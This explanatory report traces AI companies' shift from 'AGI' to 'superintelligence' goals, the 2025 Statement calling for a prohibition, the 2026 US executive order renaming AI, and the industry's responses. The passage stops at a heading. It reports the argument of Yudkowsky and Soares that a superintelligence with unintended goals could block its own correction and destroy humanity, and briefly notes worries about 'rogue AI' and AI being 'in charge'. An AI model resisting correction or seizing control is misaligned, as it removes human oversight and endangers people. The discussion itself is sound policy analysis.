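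Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered too much science fiction and hype. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company described this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any software a person can use, and work alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks.

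Those capabilities alone might describe a very good AGI, but Amodei's essay also imagined millions of copies of the system, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summed them up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a country would easily outperform large groups of experts, which is the standard for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*. It would also produce far more than a single corporation, the level of output OpenAI's founders had in mind in 2023.

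Amodei differs from the boldest forecasters about how quickly change would follow, not about how capable the system would be. He argued that experiments take time, data can be scarce, and laws and institutions slow things down, so a country of geniuses might take 5 to 10 years to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology.

Anthropic predicts a country of geniuses within two years and trains the models that might become one, so in practice it is pursuing that goal. It might answer that it was only making a forecast. Its stated mission is to help the world pass safely through the arrival of transformative AI, and it has long said that a company worried about the technology should be among those building it. Still, the capability it is pursuing matches OpenAI's aim and exceeds that of the assistant Meta calls superintelligent. Google DeepMind's named target is lower, but the researchers who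 set it expected to pass it. A rule that applied only to companies using the word "superintelligence" would therefore miss Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the most important developers.

### The declarations compared

The table gives each company's main declaration, with later definitions or safeguards where they matter. OpenAI's declaration is the most recent to change. In late November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

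| Company | Stated goal | Date | Definition given | Stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | "A safe superintelligence" | 19 June 2024 | None at first; in November 2025, a mind that can learn to do every job | Keep safety ahead of capabilities; no products on the way |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence "in the true sense of the word" | 5 January 2025 | None at first; in September 2025, AI that makes discoveries people can't make on their own | Iterative deployment; since November 2026, agreed limits and safeguards before each step up |
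| Anthropic | Safe passage through transformative AI, which it expects as "powerful AI" | 6 March 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Stronger protections as models reach set levels of capability |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | 2 April 2025 | AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks | Alignment training, plus monitoring and access limits in case the training fails |
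| xAI | AGI, with "digital superintelligence" expected by 2026 | June 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | An AI that seeks the truth |
| SoftBank | To be the largest platform provider for superintelligence | 27 June 2025 | In 2024, AI ten thousand times wiser than people | None specified |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence for everyone" | 30 July 2025 | To investors, AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way; as a product, an assistant | Care over which models to open |
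| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | 24 September 2025 | AI that improves itself and surpasses people across the board | None specified |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | 6 November 2025 | Very capable AI that tends towards one domain | Limited autonomy and human control |

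## Why did companies turn from "AGI" to "superintelligence"?

In 2023 and 2024 Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk all said they were building AGI, but by the summer of 2025 they were talking about superintelligence. There are four plausible reasons. AGI may have looked close enough that the companies wanted a further goal. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may have made the term "AGI" awkward to use. People may have tired of the term. Or a grander goal may have attracted investors and researchers more easily. More than one of these can be true, but each would have affected different companies at different times, so the dates of the declarations help distinguish them.

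### Did AGI look close?

In *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was therefore starting to aim beyond it. The timing supports him. Weeks before the post, OpenAI had shown o3, its newest reasoning model, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* ran under a headline saying the model had passed the "AGI threshold". But BGR pointed out that OpenAI had no GPT-5 to announce, and that it was reportedly struggling to train the model and behind schedule. Those difficulties gave OpenAI another reason to talk about the distant future in January 2025.

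The state of the technology explains much less about the other companies' choice of words. SSI declared superintelligence its goal in June 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model. Meta adopted the word when it had no reasoning model of its own. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had good ones by the spring of 2025, kept talking about AGI and "powerful AI".

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), it "landed with a thud" because people had expected a breakthrough and got incremental improvements. Alibaba still declared superintelligence its goal in September, and Microsoft did so in November. If companies had been choosing their words by how close the technology seemed, talk of superintelligence should have faded along with talk of AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu did give a reason like Altman's, that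 AGI was now a certainty, but that explanation works well only for OpenAI.

### Did the contract make "AGI" an awkward word?

Until October 2025, a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft meant that Microsoft could lose access to newer models if OpenAI's board declared AGI. Goldman reported in August that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the negotiations. She also cited a Wired report that people at OpenAI had argued over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI later. Both companies therefore had a reason to prefer a term that was not tied to such a clause, such as "superintelligence".

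The new contract explains why Microsoft announced its superintelligence team when it did, nine days later, but not why it chose the word "superintelligence". The contract gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI, in those words, so Suleyman could have used the term freely. Instead he wrote that Microsoft would "reject narratives about a race to AGI", as Goldman and Kahn reported.

OpenAI kept using the term "AGI" in public. While the old clause was in force, Altman wrote that the company was confident it could build AGI. In December 2025, when any formal declaration of AGI would have needed an expert panel's approval, he said on a podcast, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". The remark was casual and had no legal effect, but an executive who was avoiding the term for contractual reasons would not have made it. The clause also bound only OpenAI and Microsoft, so it can't explain Meta's or SSI's choice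 of words.

### Had the word worn out?

The term AGI was never precise. Goldman traced it to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation. In the early 2000s the researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised it. By Voss's account, they meant a system that could learn to do any cognitive task a competent person can, which leaves open who counts as competent. Others have since defined it as matching an expert in every field.

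Complaints about the term multiplied in 2025, and the most prominent came from people who were raising money to build it:

- On 5 January Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS. The interview came out on the day he posted *Reflections*. He preferred OpenAI's own five-level scale of progress.
- In June he told a conference held by the data company Snowflake that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter", because people define it differently and even the same person often does. AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025) reports that he thought the date on which anyone declared AGI or superintelligence mattered far less than the steady rate of progress.
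- On 30 July a podcast released an interview in which Amodei called both terms "totally meaningless". The Singju Post (2025) has the transcript. He said superintelligence sounded like "a marketing term", designed "to activate people's dopamine". He had already dismissed AGI in similar words at the World Economic Forum, as Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans"* reported.
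- In August Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term".

Altman's first complaint about the term "AGI" is the most revealing because he made it when he announced a goal beyond AGI, seven months before the remark that reporters usually quote. It is good evidence that weariness with the term played a part in OpenAI's turn to "superintelligence".

The vagueness of "AGI" doesn't explain why Sam Altman chose "superintelligence", which is no clearer. In October 2025 he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence, whatever it's called these days". Two months later he said of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's Charter had defined it in 2018 and the contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it again, in dollars. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI'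 might have already "whooshed by"* reports his proposal that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to superintelligence. He suggested defining superintelligence as a system that does a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person can, even with AI's help.

This is much stricter than the test he gave in Berlin that September. The last condition raises the standard as AI improves, because the person's AI helper improves too. There is also no agreed way to score a president's performance. The definition came eleven months after OpenAI announced the goal, so a wish for precision can't have prompted the change.

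A more practical problem with AGI was that people had begun to expect it. At OpenAI the head of sales had called her team "AGI Sherpas", and Sutskever had led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!". After GPT-5's release, Goertzel said the model was impressive but nowhere near AGI, since it lacked real understanding, continuous learning and grounded experience. A company that had said it knew how to build AGI would face that sort of comparison with every release, but people did not yet expect superintelligence and so could not complain that it was late.

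Companies still used the term "AGI", however. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology in 2026 that text models were "going to go to AGI". Executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled", meaning roughly that they were convinced AGI was coming. Goldman based her "vibe shift" on remarks by executives, investors and researchers, not on how often companies used each term. Several of the people she quoted wanted fewer grand claims of any kind. Eric Schmidt had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by the summer he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, said that markets reward execution, not "someday superintelligence" narratives. If fatigue had been the main cause, the companies would probably have chosen a plainer word.

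Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, suspected a different motive. He told Goldman that Altman had played down AGI to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models, and compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Tegmark campaigns for regulation, so he was not neutral, though a vague target is harder to regulate. But a company hoping to avoid lawmakers' attention would be unwise to adopt "superintelligence", a word Altman himself had linked to human extinction.

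### Did a bigger goal bring in money and researchers?

Goldman and Kahn called the superintelligence label "better marketing than science" because no such system existed and scientists disagreed over whether current methods could produce one. Marketing fits more of the declarations than any other explanation. SSI had a name and a founder but no product when it reached a valuation of $32 billion. Masayoshi Son made his declarations to SoftBank's shareholders. Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in the same memo that introduced the researchers he had hired from rivals, and Microsoft's new team already included people from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

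At OpenAI, the link with money is plain from Altman's October interview with Stratechery. He spoke of "AGI, superintelligence, whatever it's called these days" when asked for the one idea behind the company's recent deals, which the interviewer said the Financial Times had valued at about a trillion dollars. Altman expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for the deals eventually, but said the company would have to help its partners with financing "ahead of revenue". A company needs to describe a very large reward when it asks others to build so much before it can pay.

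Hiring may have mattered as much. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to talk to Zuckerberg, and that Anthropic had refused to raise anyone's pay in response. He said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in a company's mission. Amodei was praising his own staff, but if researchers do choose employers partly for their mission, Meta, which was known for social media, had good reason to announce a more exciting one.

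Anthropic is also the best evidence that a company could do without the word, because investors could look at its good models and fast growth. It had raised a little under $20 billion by the time of the interview. Amodei said he had pitched investors on efficiency, telling them Anthropic could do for $100 million what others needed $1 billion to do. He put revenue at more than $4 billion, up from $1 billion at the start of the year.

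Anthropic's case suggests that the companies that most needed the word "superintelligence" were those asking people to bet on what they would do later. SSI had released no model, Meta's models had disappointed, Microsoft's contract had kept its own models small, and SoftBank wasn't promising to build one. OpenAI doesn't fit that description. In January 2025 it was the best-known AI company in the world, and two weeks after *Reflections* Altman was telling followers to lower their expectations. OpenAI probably began the change more because AGI seemed close and Altman was impatient with the term, and the cost of its data centres gave it a reason to continue. Once it had adopted the new term, any competitor that still promised only AGI risked sounding less ambitious.

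None of this shows that the companies were insincere, since people can believe in a goal that also helps them raise money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies were explicitly aiming to build systems smarter than any human, and that this was dangerous "whatever you call this".

### The sceptics of 2025 and the results of 2026

Many academics doubted in 2025 that the companies could build even AGI with the methods they were using. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", the large language models behind products like ChatGPT. Five months later, Meta announced that superintelligence was in sight. Most researchers in the field seemed to share LeCun's view. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial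 Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought the companies' claims were a way to justify their investments, which he said "have to pay off". He thought even their warnings served them, because an executive who says the technology is too dangerous for anyone else to run is asking everyone else to depend on him. He expected computers to take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever did.

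Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University had a less cynical explanation for the difference in opinion between companies and universities. People who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at companies that use them. That would leave universities with a disproportionate share of doubters, so neither group's majority view is as informative as it looks.

The results of 2026, including the discoveries OpenAI's unreleased model made in mathematics, are strong evidence against the idea that these methods were reaching their limits. In the July 2025 interview, Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20% or 25%. Sixteen months later, they were still improving quickly.

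LeCun's sentence itself is harder to refute, because of the word "just". Developers had already added reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures, and Amodei said Anthropic was developing new techniques every day. A sceptic can fairly say that scale alone didn't produce the models of 2026. But on that reading the sentence loses most of its force, because the additions came from the same companies working on the same kind of model, and progress didn't have to wait for a replacement for it. The survey question has the same weakness, since "current approaches" could mean the recipe of 2023 or whatever the companies would do next.

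Two parts of the sceptics' case remain. The first is continual learning, which Goertzel had listed among the abilities GPT-5 lacked. A person gets better at a job by doing it, while a language model's parameters stay fixed after training. Patel called this "a huge, huge problem". Amodei replied that ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never read another textbook would still make a great many discoveries. He also expected longer context windows, which let a model take more text into account at once, to fill much of the gap. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 support his argument, because the model made them without learning on the job. But developers hadn't solved continual learning by August 2026, when a rumour that SSI had done so was still news.

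The other is judgement on work that has no clear right answer. In July 2025 Amodei acknowledged that models were improving faster at mathematics and code than at "more subjective tasks", and called this a temporary obstacle. Epoch AI's tests in November 2026 found a similar gap. Nearly every model was far better than its predecessor of a year before, so the obstacle may still prove temporary. These results mean that Kersting's argument about the diversity of human intelligence has held up better than the claim that the methods would stall. Kersting could be right about the companies' motives even if the companies are right about the technology.

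### What the executive order did to the word

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". At the United Nations that month he had complained that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake (Schwartz, 2026, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior", and about 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The order cites no other consultation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

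The executive order covers letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. Agencies "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the order applies, according to *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026). Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording (the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The State Department extended the rule to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, 2026).

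The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that a federal statute already gives "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition requires no particular level of ability, so it covers spam filters and software that suggests films. Bostrom used "superintelligence" for a system far beyond the best human minds, and even Meta's consumer version meant an unusually capable assistant.

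This may change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old statutory definition. It also found that agencies were mixing the terms. The Energy Department, for example, announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy", but in the same week as Giella's report he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and needed some care.

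Others have refused to follow. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that the new Congress would reserve "super intelligence" for a model at or near that "high bar". The technology industry mostly still writes "superintelligence" as one word and uses it to mean something extraordinary. Giella reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang recently used it to describe systems a thousand times smarter than people.

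The federal term, "Super Intelligence", sounds the same as the industry's "superintelligence" and differs in print only by a space and two capital letters. This confusion matters most to people who want to restrict the technology. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, in the strong sense of the word. A bill that left the term undefined would invite an argument over whether it covered a handful of future systems or every piece of AI the government already uses.

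## Did the declarations prompt the calls for a prohibition?

The Future of Life Institute and others had been calling for a halt since 2023, when most of the AI companies still said they were building AGI. The Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, nine months after Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming beyond AGI and twelve weeks after Zuckerberg's letter. Its organisers partly presented it as a reply to the companies.

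### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would stay in force until there is both:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that many leading AI companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade". They defined superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lowers the bar to "most cognitive tasks". (The institute's website dates the release 27 March 2026, but it went out with the Statement in October 2025.)

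More than 700 people had signed by the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Among them were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of the list was unusual for a letter about AI, including Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Vatican's AI expert Paolo Benanti, the actor Stephen Fry and a serving OpenAI employee. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, interpreted the inclusion of Bannon and the commentator Glenn Beck as an attempt by the organisers to reach Trump's movement while his White House staff were trying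 to reduce limits on AI.

Anyone could then sign online. The Future of Life Institute's end-of-October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first evening and almost 65,000 by the time of writing. Growth then slowed, and in July 2026 the Statement's own page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A month earlier, a list of open letters on the Institute's website had shown 134,015, but that list also dates the Statement a month too early, and the lower figure fits the October counts better.

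The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the poll, 64% wanted superhuman AI either never to be developed or not to be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Mary-Anne Williams, who works on AI at the University of New South Wales, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" in Asia Times. The sentence can be read either way, depending on whether anyone can ever meet the conditions. It also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would count as "strong".

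Time reported that the organisers deliberately kept the statement minimal to attract a broad range of signatories. Its stated aim, in the preamble, is to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, placed the statement between two open letters from 2023 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* (2025). It is more prescriptive than the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, but unlike the Future of Life Institute's own letter of March 2023, it doesn't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

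### Could anyone enforce it?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that any workable version of the proposed ban "would not feel nice to sign". On the podcast Doom Debates, he argued that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that the definition would probably catch useful systems too. He imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, sped up AI research and reasoned about law better than any lawyer, without endangering anyone. He guessed that such an AI would exist by about 2030. He also thought researchers couldn't find out whether a superintelligence was safe without building large parts of one. A ban, he argued, would therefore leave that work to one officially approved group, and this monopoly could itself be dangerous.

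Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. A regulator would list the harms that society won't accept, and companies would have to show independent experts that their systems wouldn't cause them. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said a rule against drugs that stop babies' limbs from growing would have been a poor response, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead make companies run trials and measure every side effect. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark agreed that governments treat other technologies this way.

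The policy Tegmark had in mind therefore didn't need the word "superintelligence". The word helped the campaign, because a sentence about licensing would have attracted far less support from royals and actors.

The most detailed plan for a real prohibition supports part of Ball's objection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes what the Statement could look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their treaty, which the United States and China would lead, nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and training that used more than a hundredth of that limit would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top AI chips, worth about $500,000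 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these can make a model more capable without more computing power.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public, took about four times as much computing as the proposed treaty would allow. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, but it would stop companies from training new ones of a size that was ordinary in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need. They accept that the world would lose some useful AI and think the loss is worth it. Their treaty is much broader than the sentence that tens of thousands of people signed.

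### The calls that came first

The institute's letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt covering every system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, refused to sign. He wrote in Time on 29 March that the letter was "asking for too little" and that the key issue was what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. He wanted a worldwide halt with no end date.

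Tegmark also wanted a pause longer than six months. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* reported that, half a year after the letter, he said companies should not build more powerful models "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards". The Statement of 2025 also calls for a halt until somebody shows that the technology is safe. Tegmark's position therefore changed less than the move from "pause" to "prohibition" suggests. The scope of the halt changed more, narrowing from every model more powerful than GPT-4 to superintelligence alone.

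Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute day to day, had argued for a wider halt. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), reissued in March 2025, urged people to "close the gates" to AGI as well as superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and several co-authors, called for governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. It was published in October 2024, three months before Altman declared superintelligence OpenAI's aim.

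The best-known argument for stopping came out in September 2025, between Zuckerberg's letter and the Statement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, depends on how developers make AI, and it would work just as well if no company had ever used the word "superintelligence". The argument has four main steps:

- Developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the system performs well. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, the contrast is between systems that are "grown" and systems that are "crafted".
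- Nobody can read those numbers well enough to explain a given choice, or set them by hand to give the system a chosen goal. It may end up with goals that nobody intended.
- Developers can correct a weak system with the wrong goals. A superintelligent one could prevent the correction, and might wipe people out deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing something else.
- People would therefore get no second attempt, so a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, whoever built it.

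Many researchers accept the first two steps but doubt that the last is certain. Scher and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the book, report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even a 10% risk is far too high.

The companies' ambitions matter to this argument only because they affect how soon superintelligence might arrive. Scher and colleagues mention that many laboratories aim to build AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, but they spend much more space on why alignment is hard. They quote Altman's 2015 warning about extinction rather than any of his declarations.

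### The declarations as evidence

The Statement's claim that building superintelligence was the "stated goal" of "many leading AI companies" would have been wrong in October 2024, when Safe Superintelligence had declared that goal but OpenAI, Meta and xAI had not. A year later OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba had declared it too, so the claim was fair, although the phrase "in the coming decade" fitted OpenAI better than the others. Microsoft announced its superintelligence team fifteen days after the Statement, so that announcement could not have prompted it.

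The Future of Life Institute was less careful in its poll report, where it wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and others "have openly declared" that they are racing to expert-level or superhuman AI. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had mostly avoided the word "superintelligence". More important, declaring a goal isn't the same as declaring a race. "Racing" is the organisers' reasonable description of what happens when several companies want the same thing, but few of the companies would have put it that way.

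Tegmark made the most direct use of the declarations. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said most people want tools they can control, such as AI that helps cure cancer, but the companies were "talking about superintelligence," which he described as building a new, smarter species. He said he had known the heads of these companies for years, and that in private they usually told him superintelligence was inevitable and so dangerous that only they could build it safely. He therefore didn't need the declarations to know what the companies wanted, but he could hardly have built a public campaign on private conversations. The declarations gave him public statements he could quote.

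Williams is the clearest example of a signatory responding to the companies. She wrote that superintelligence had turned from science fiction into "a concrete engineering goal for the coming decade", and that she and hundreds of others had signed "in response". She thought governance had until then focused on how people apply AI and neglected what the companies ultimately meant to build.

Russell also relied on the companies' statements, but on older ones. He described superintelligence as a technology that "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction". The developers had mostly given that warning in 2023 or earlier. Once they had also adopted superintelligence as a goal, critics could cite the two statements together, which made Altman's 2015 post far more damaging to OpenAI after *Reflections* than before it.

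The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote that he wanted AI that cures diseases, but not AI that imitates people, "grooms" children, turns everyone into "slop junkies" (addicts of low-quality generated content) and makes fortunes from advertising. He said of the second kind, "that's what these big tech companies mean when they talk about building 'Superintelligence'". Nolan (2025) noted in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that Gordon-Levitt had recently criticised Meta's AI products. A prohibition on superintelligence as the preamble defines it would still allow all of those products. Gordon-Levitt's reading makes sense only because Zuckerberg had used the word for a consumer assistant. Meta's loose use of the word probably brought the campaign supporters whose complaint had little to do with Bostrom's idea.

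The Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that critics had dismissed superintelligence because the idea lacked mainstream scientific and public support, and thought the range of signatories showed that opinion was changing. The companies' declarations also made the idea harder to dismiss as fantasy, since Meta had told its investors that superintelligence was in sight.

### Worry, target and timing

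The declarations did not cause the worry, since Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Aguirre had all asked for a halt by the end of 2023. Aguirre told Time at the launch that "the beliefs are already there" and that people only needed to feel free to state them. The institute's case has not depended on the declarations since then, either. In a statement on the UN General Assembly of September 2026, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. He still blamed Silicon Valley's race, but the word "superintelligence" appeared only in the headline. His main evidence was that companies had "already lost control of their products", in a month when world leaders were discussing the attack on Hugging Face.

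The declarations gave the campaign its target. Campaigners had warned of "superintelligence" for years, but the companies now named it as something they planned to build, which made a narrow prohibition possible. Aguirre's essay had opposed AGI as well, but the Statement leaves out AGI, which many potential signatories thought harmless or even desirable. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post complained that the Statement should have covered both, because anyone who could build AGI could build superintelligence by adding hardware. Another replied that there probably wasn't enough agreement on AGI yet. If the companies had kept to AGI, the institute would probably still have run a campaign, but it would have had to argue that their stated goal led to something worse, and fewer people would have signed.

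The evidence that the declarations determined the timing of the calls is weak. The organisers told Time that they had started a new campaign, with a narrower focus, because they believed superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years. More than a year later, no known system meets the definition of superintelligence in their preamble, although the two years haven't yet passed. Tegmark was more cautious, telling The World that superintelligence might take two, five or ten years, depending on whom one asked.

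The failure of the 2023 letter explains why the 2025 statement called for a prohibition. None of the major companies paused, and Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding xAI while he called for others to stop. This time Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers without expecting any of them to sign. He told O'Brien that he sympathized with them, because each feared that a rival would overtake any company that stopped. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. His precedent was human cloning, which governments banned after scientists and the public came to find it repugnant, even though it could have been very profitable. This plan relies on public opinion and the law, so it needs a target that people can learn to find repugnant, and a request to delay training the next model by six months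 would not have provided one.

The timing is loosely consistent with the declarations having prompted the calls. The institute's pollsters were interviewing people by 29 September, so the organisers had started work within two months of Zuckerberg's letter. Collecting 700 prominent signatures might take about that long, but none of the organisers named the letter as the trigger. Yudkowsky and Soares's book also came out in September, and AFP noted an open letter at the United Nations that month asking governments to agree on "red lines for AI" by the end of 2026.

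The companies' own dates mostly don't match the organisers' "one to two years" either. Altman was talking about 2030, and Meta, Alibaba and Safe Superintelligence had given no date. Musk's and Anthropic's forecasts came closest. If a company statement did bring the campaign forward, it was more likely a short forecast like Anthropic's than OpenAI's or Meta's announcement of a new goal.

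## How did the companies answer the call in 2025?

The heads of the large American AI companies did not sign the Statement on Superintelligence, and the main news reports of its launch include no reply from them. Their views on a ban have to be inferred from what they said that autumn for other reasons. The two most useful documents, one from OpenAI and one from Microsoft, came out on 6 November 2025, fifteen days after the Statement. Both show where the companies stood on the same question, but neither mentions the Statement.

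### Who signed

Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk did not sign the Statement, and neither did David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy at the White House. Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, called Altman's silence "striking" because he had signed earlier warnings about AI. The chief executives probably knew about the Statement, because Tegmark had written to all the major American developers. O'Brien and Nolan covered the launch without quoting a company.

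The Future of Life Institute (2025) later checked whether staff at eight developers had signed the call. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, none of them in corporate leadership. The institute found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud business, although its October newsletter had mentioned researchers from Meta. The low numbers are believable because the institute organised the call and had good reason to find as many names as it could. They are poor evidence of what staff thought, because few people will publicly ask the government to ban their employer's main project.

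Of the eight chief executives, only Peng Zhang of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed. The Statement calls for a prohibition but doesn't commit signatories to stopping work in the meantime, so Zhang could sign it without changing anything at Z.ai.

Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. In November 2025, according to the institute, he said, "Long-term, AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans." Much the same worry lay behind the Statement, but Musk had already decided he would rather take part than watch. The institute's record of what leaders said about extreme risks that autumn includes nothing new from Meta. For Google DeepMind, it lists a September update to the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which by then covered "rogue AI".

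On 21 October, the day before the Statement's launch, Anthropic published a reply to Sacks. He had accused the company on 14 October of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). In the reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei stressed how much the company agreed with the Trump administration and wrote that there were "risks we will not take, even if they would make money", without naming any. He supported a national standard for AI and a California law, SB 53, that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, though publishing a protocol doesn't oblige anyone to stop building. Having just answered a charge of using fear to win regulation, he had little to gain from backing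 a ban the next day.

### What OpenAI published on 6 November

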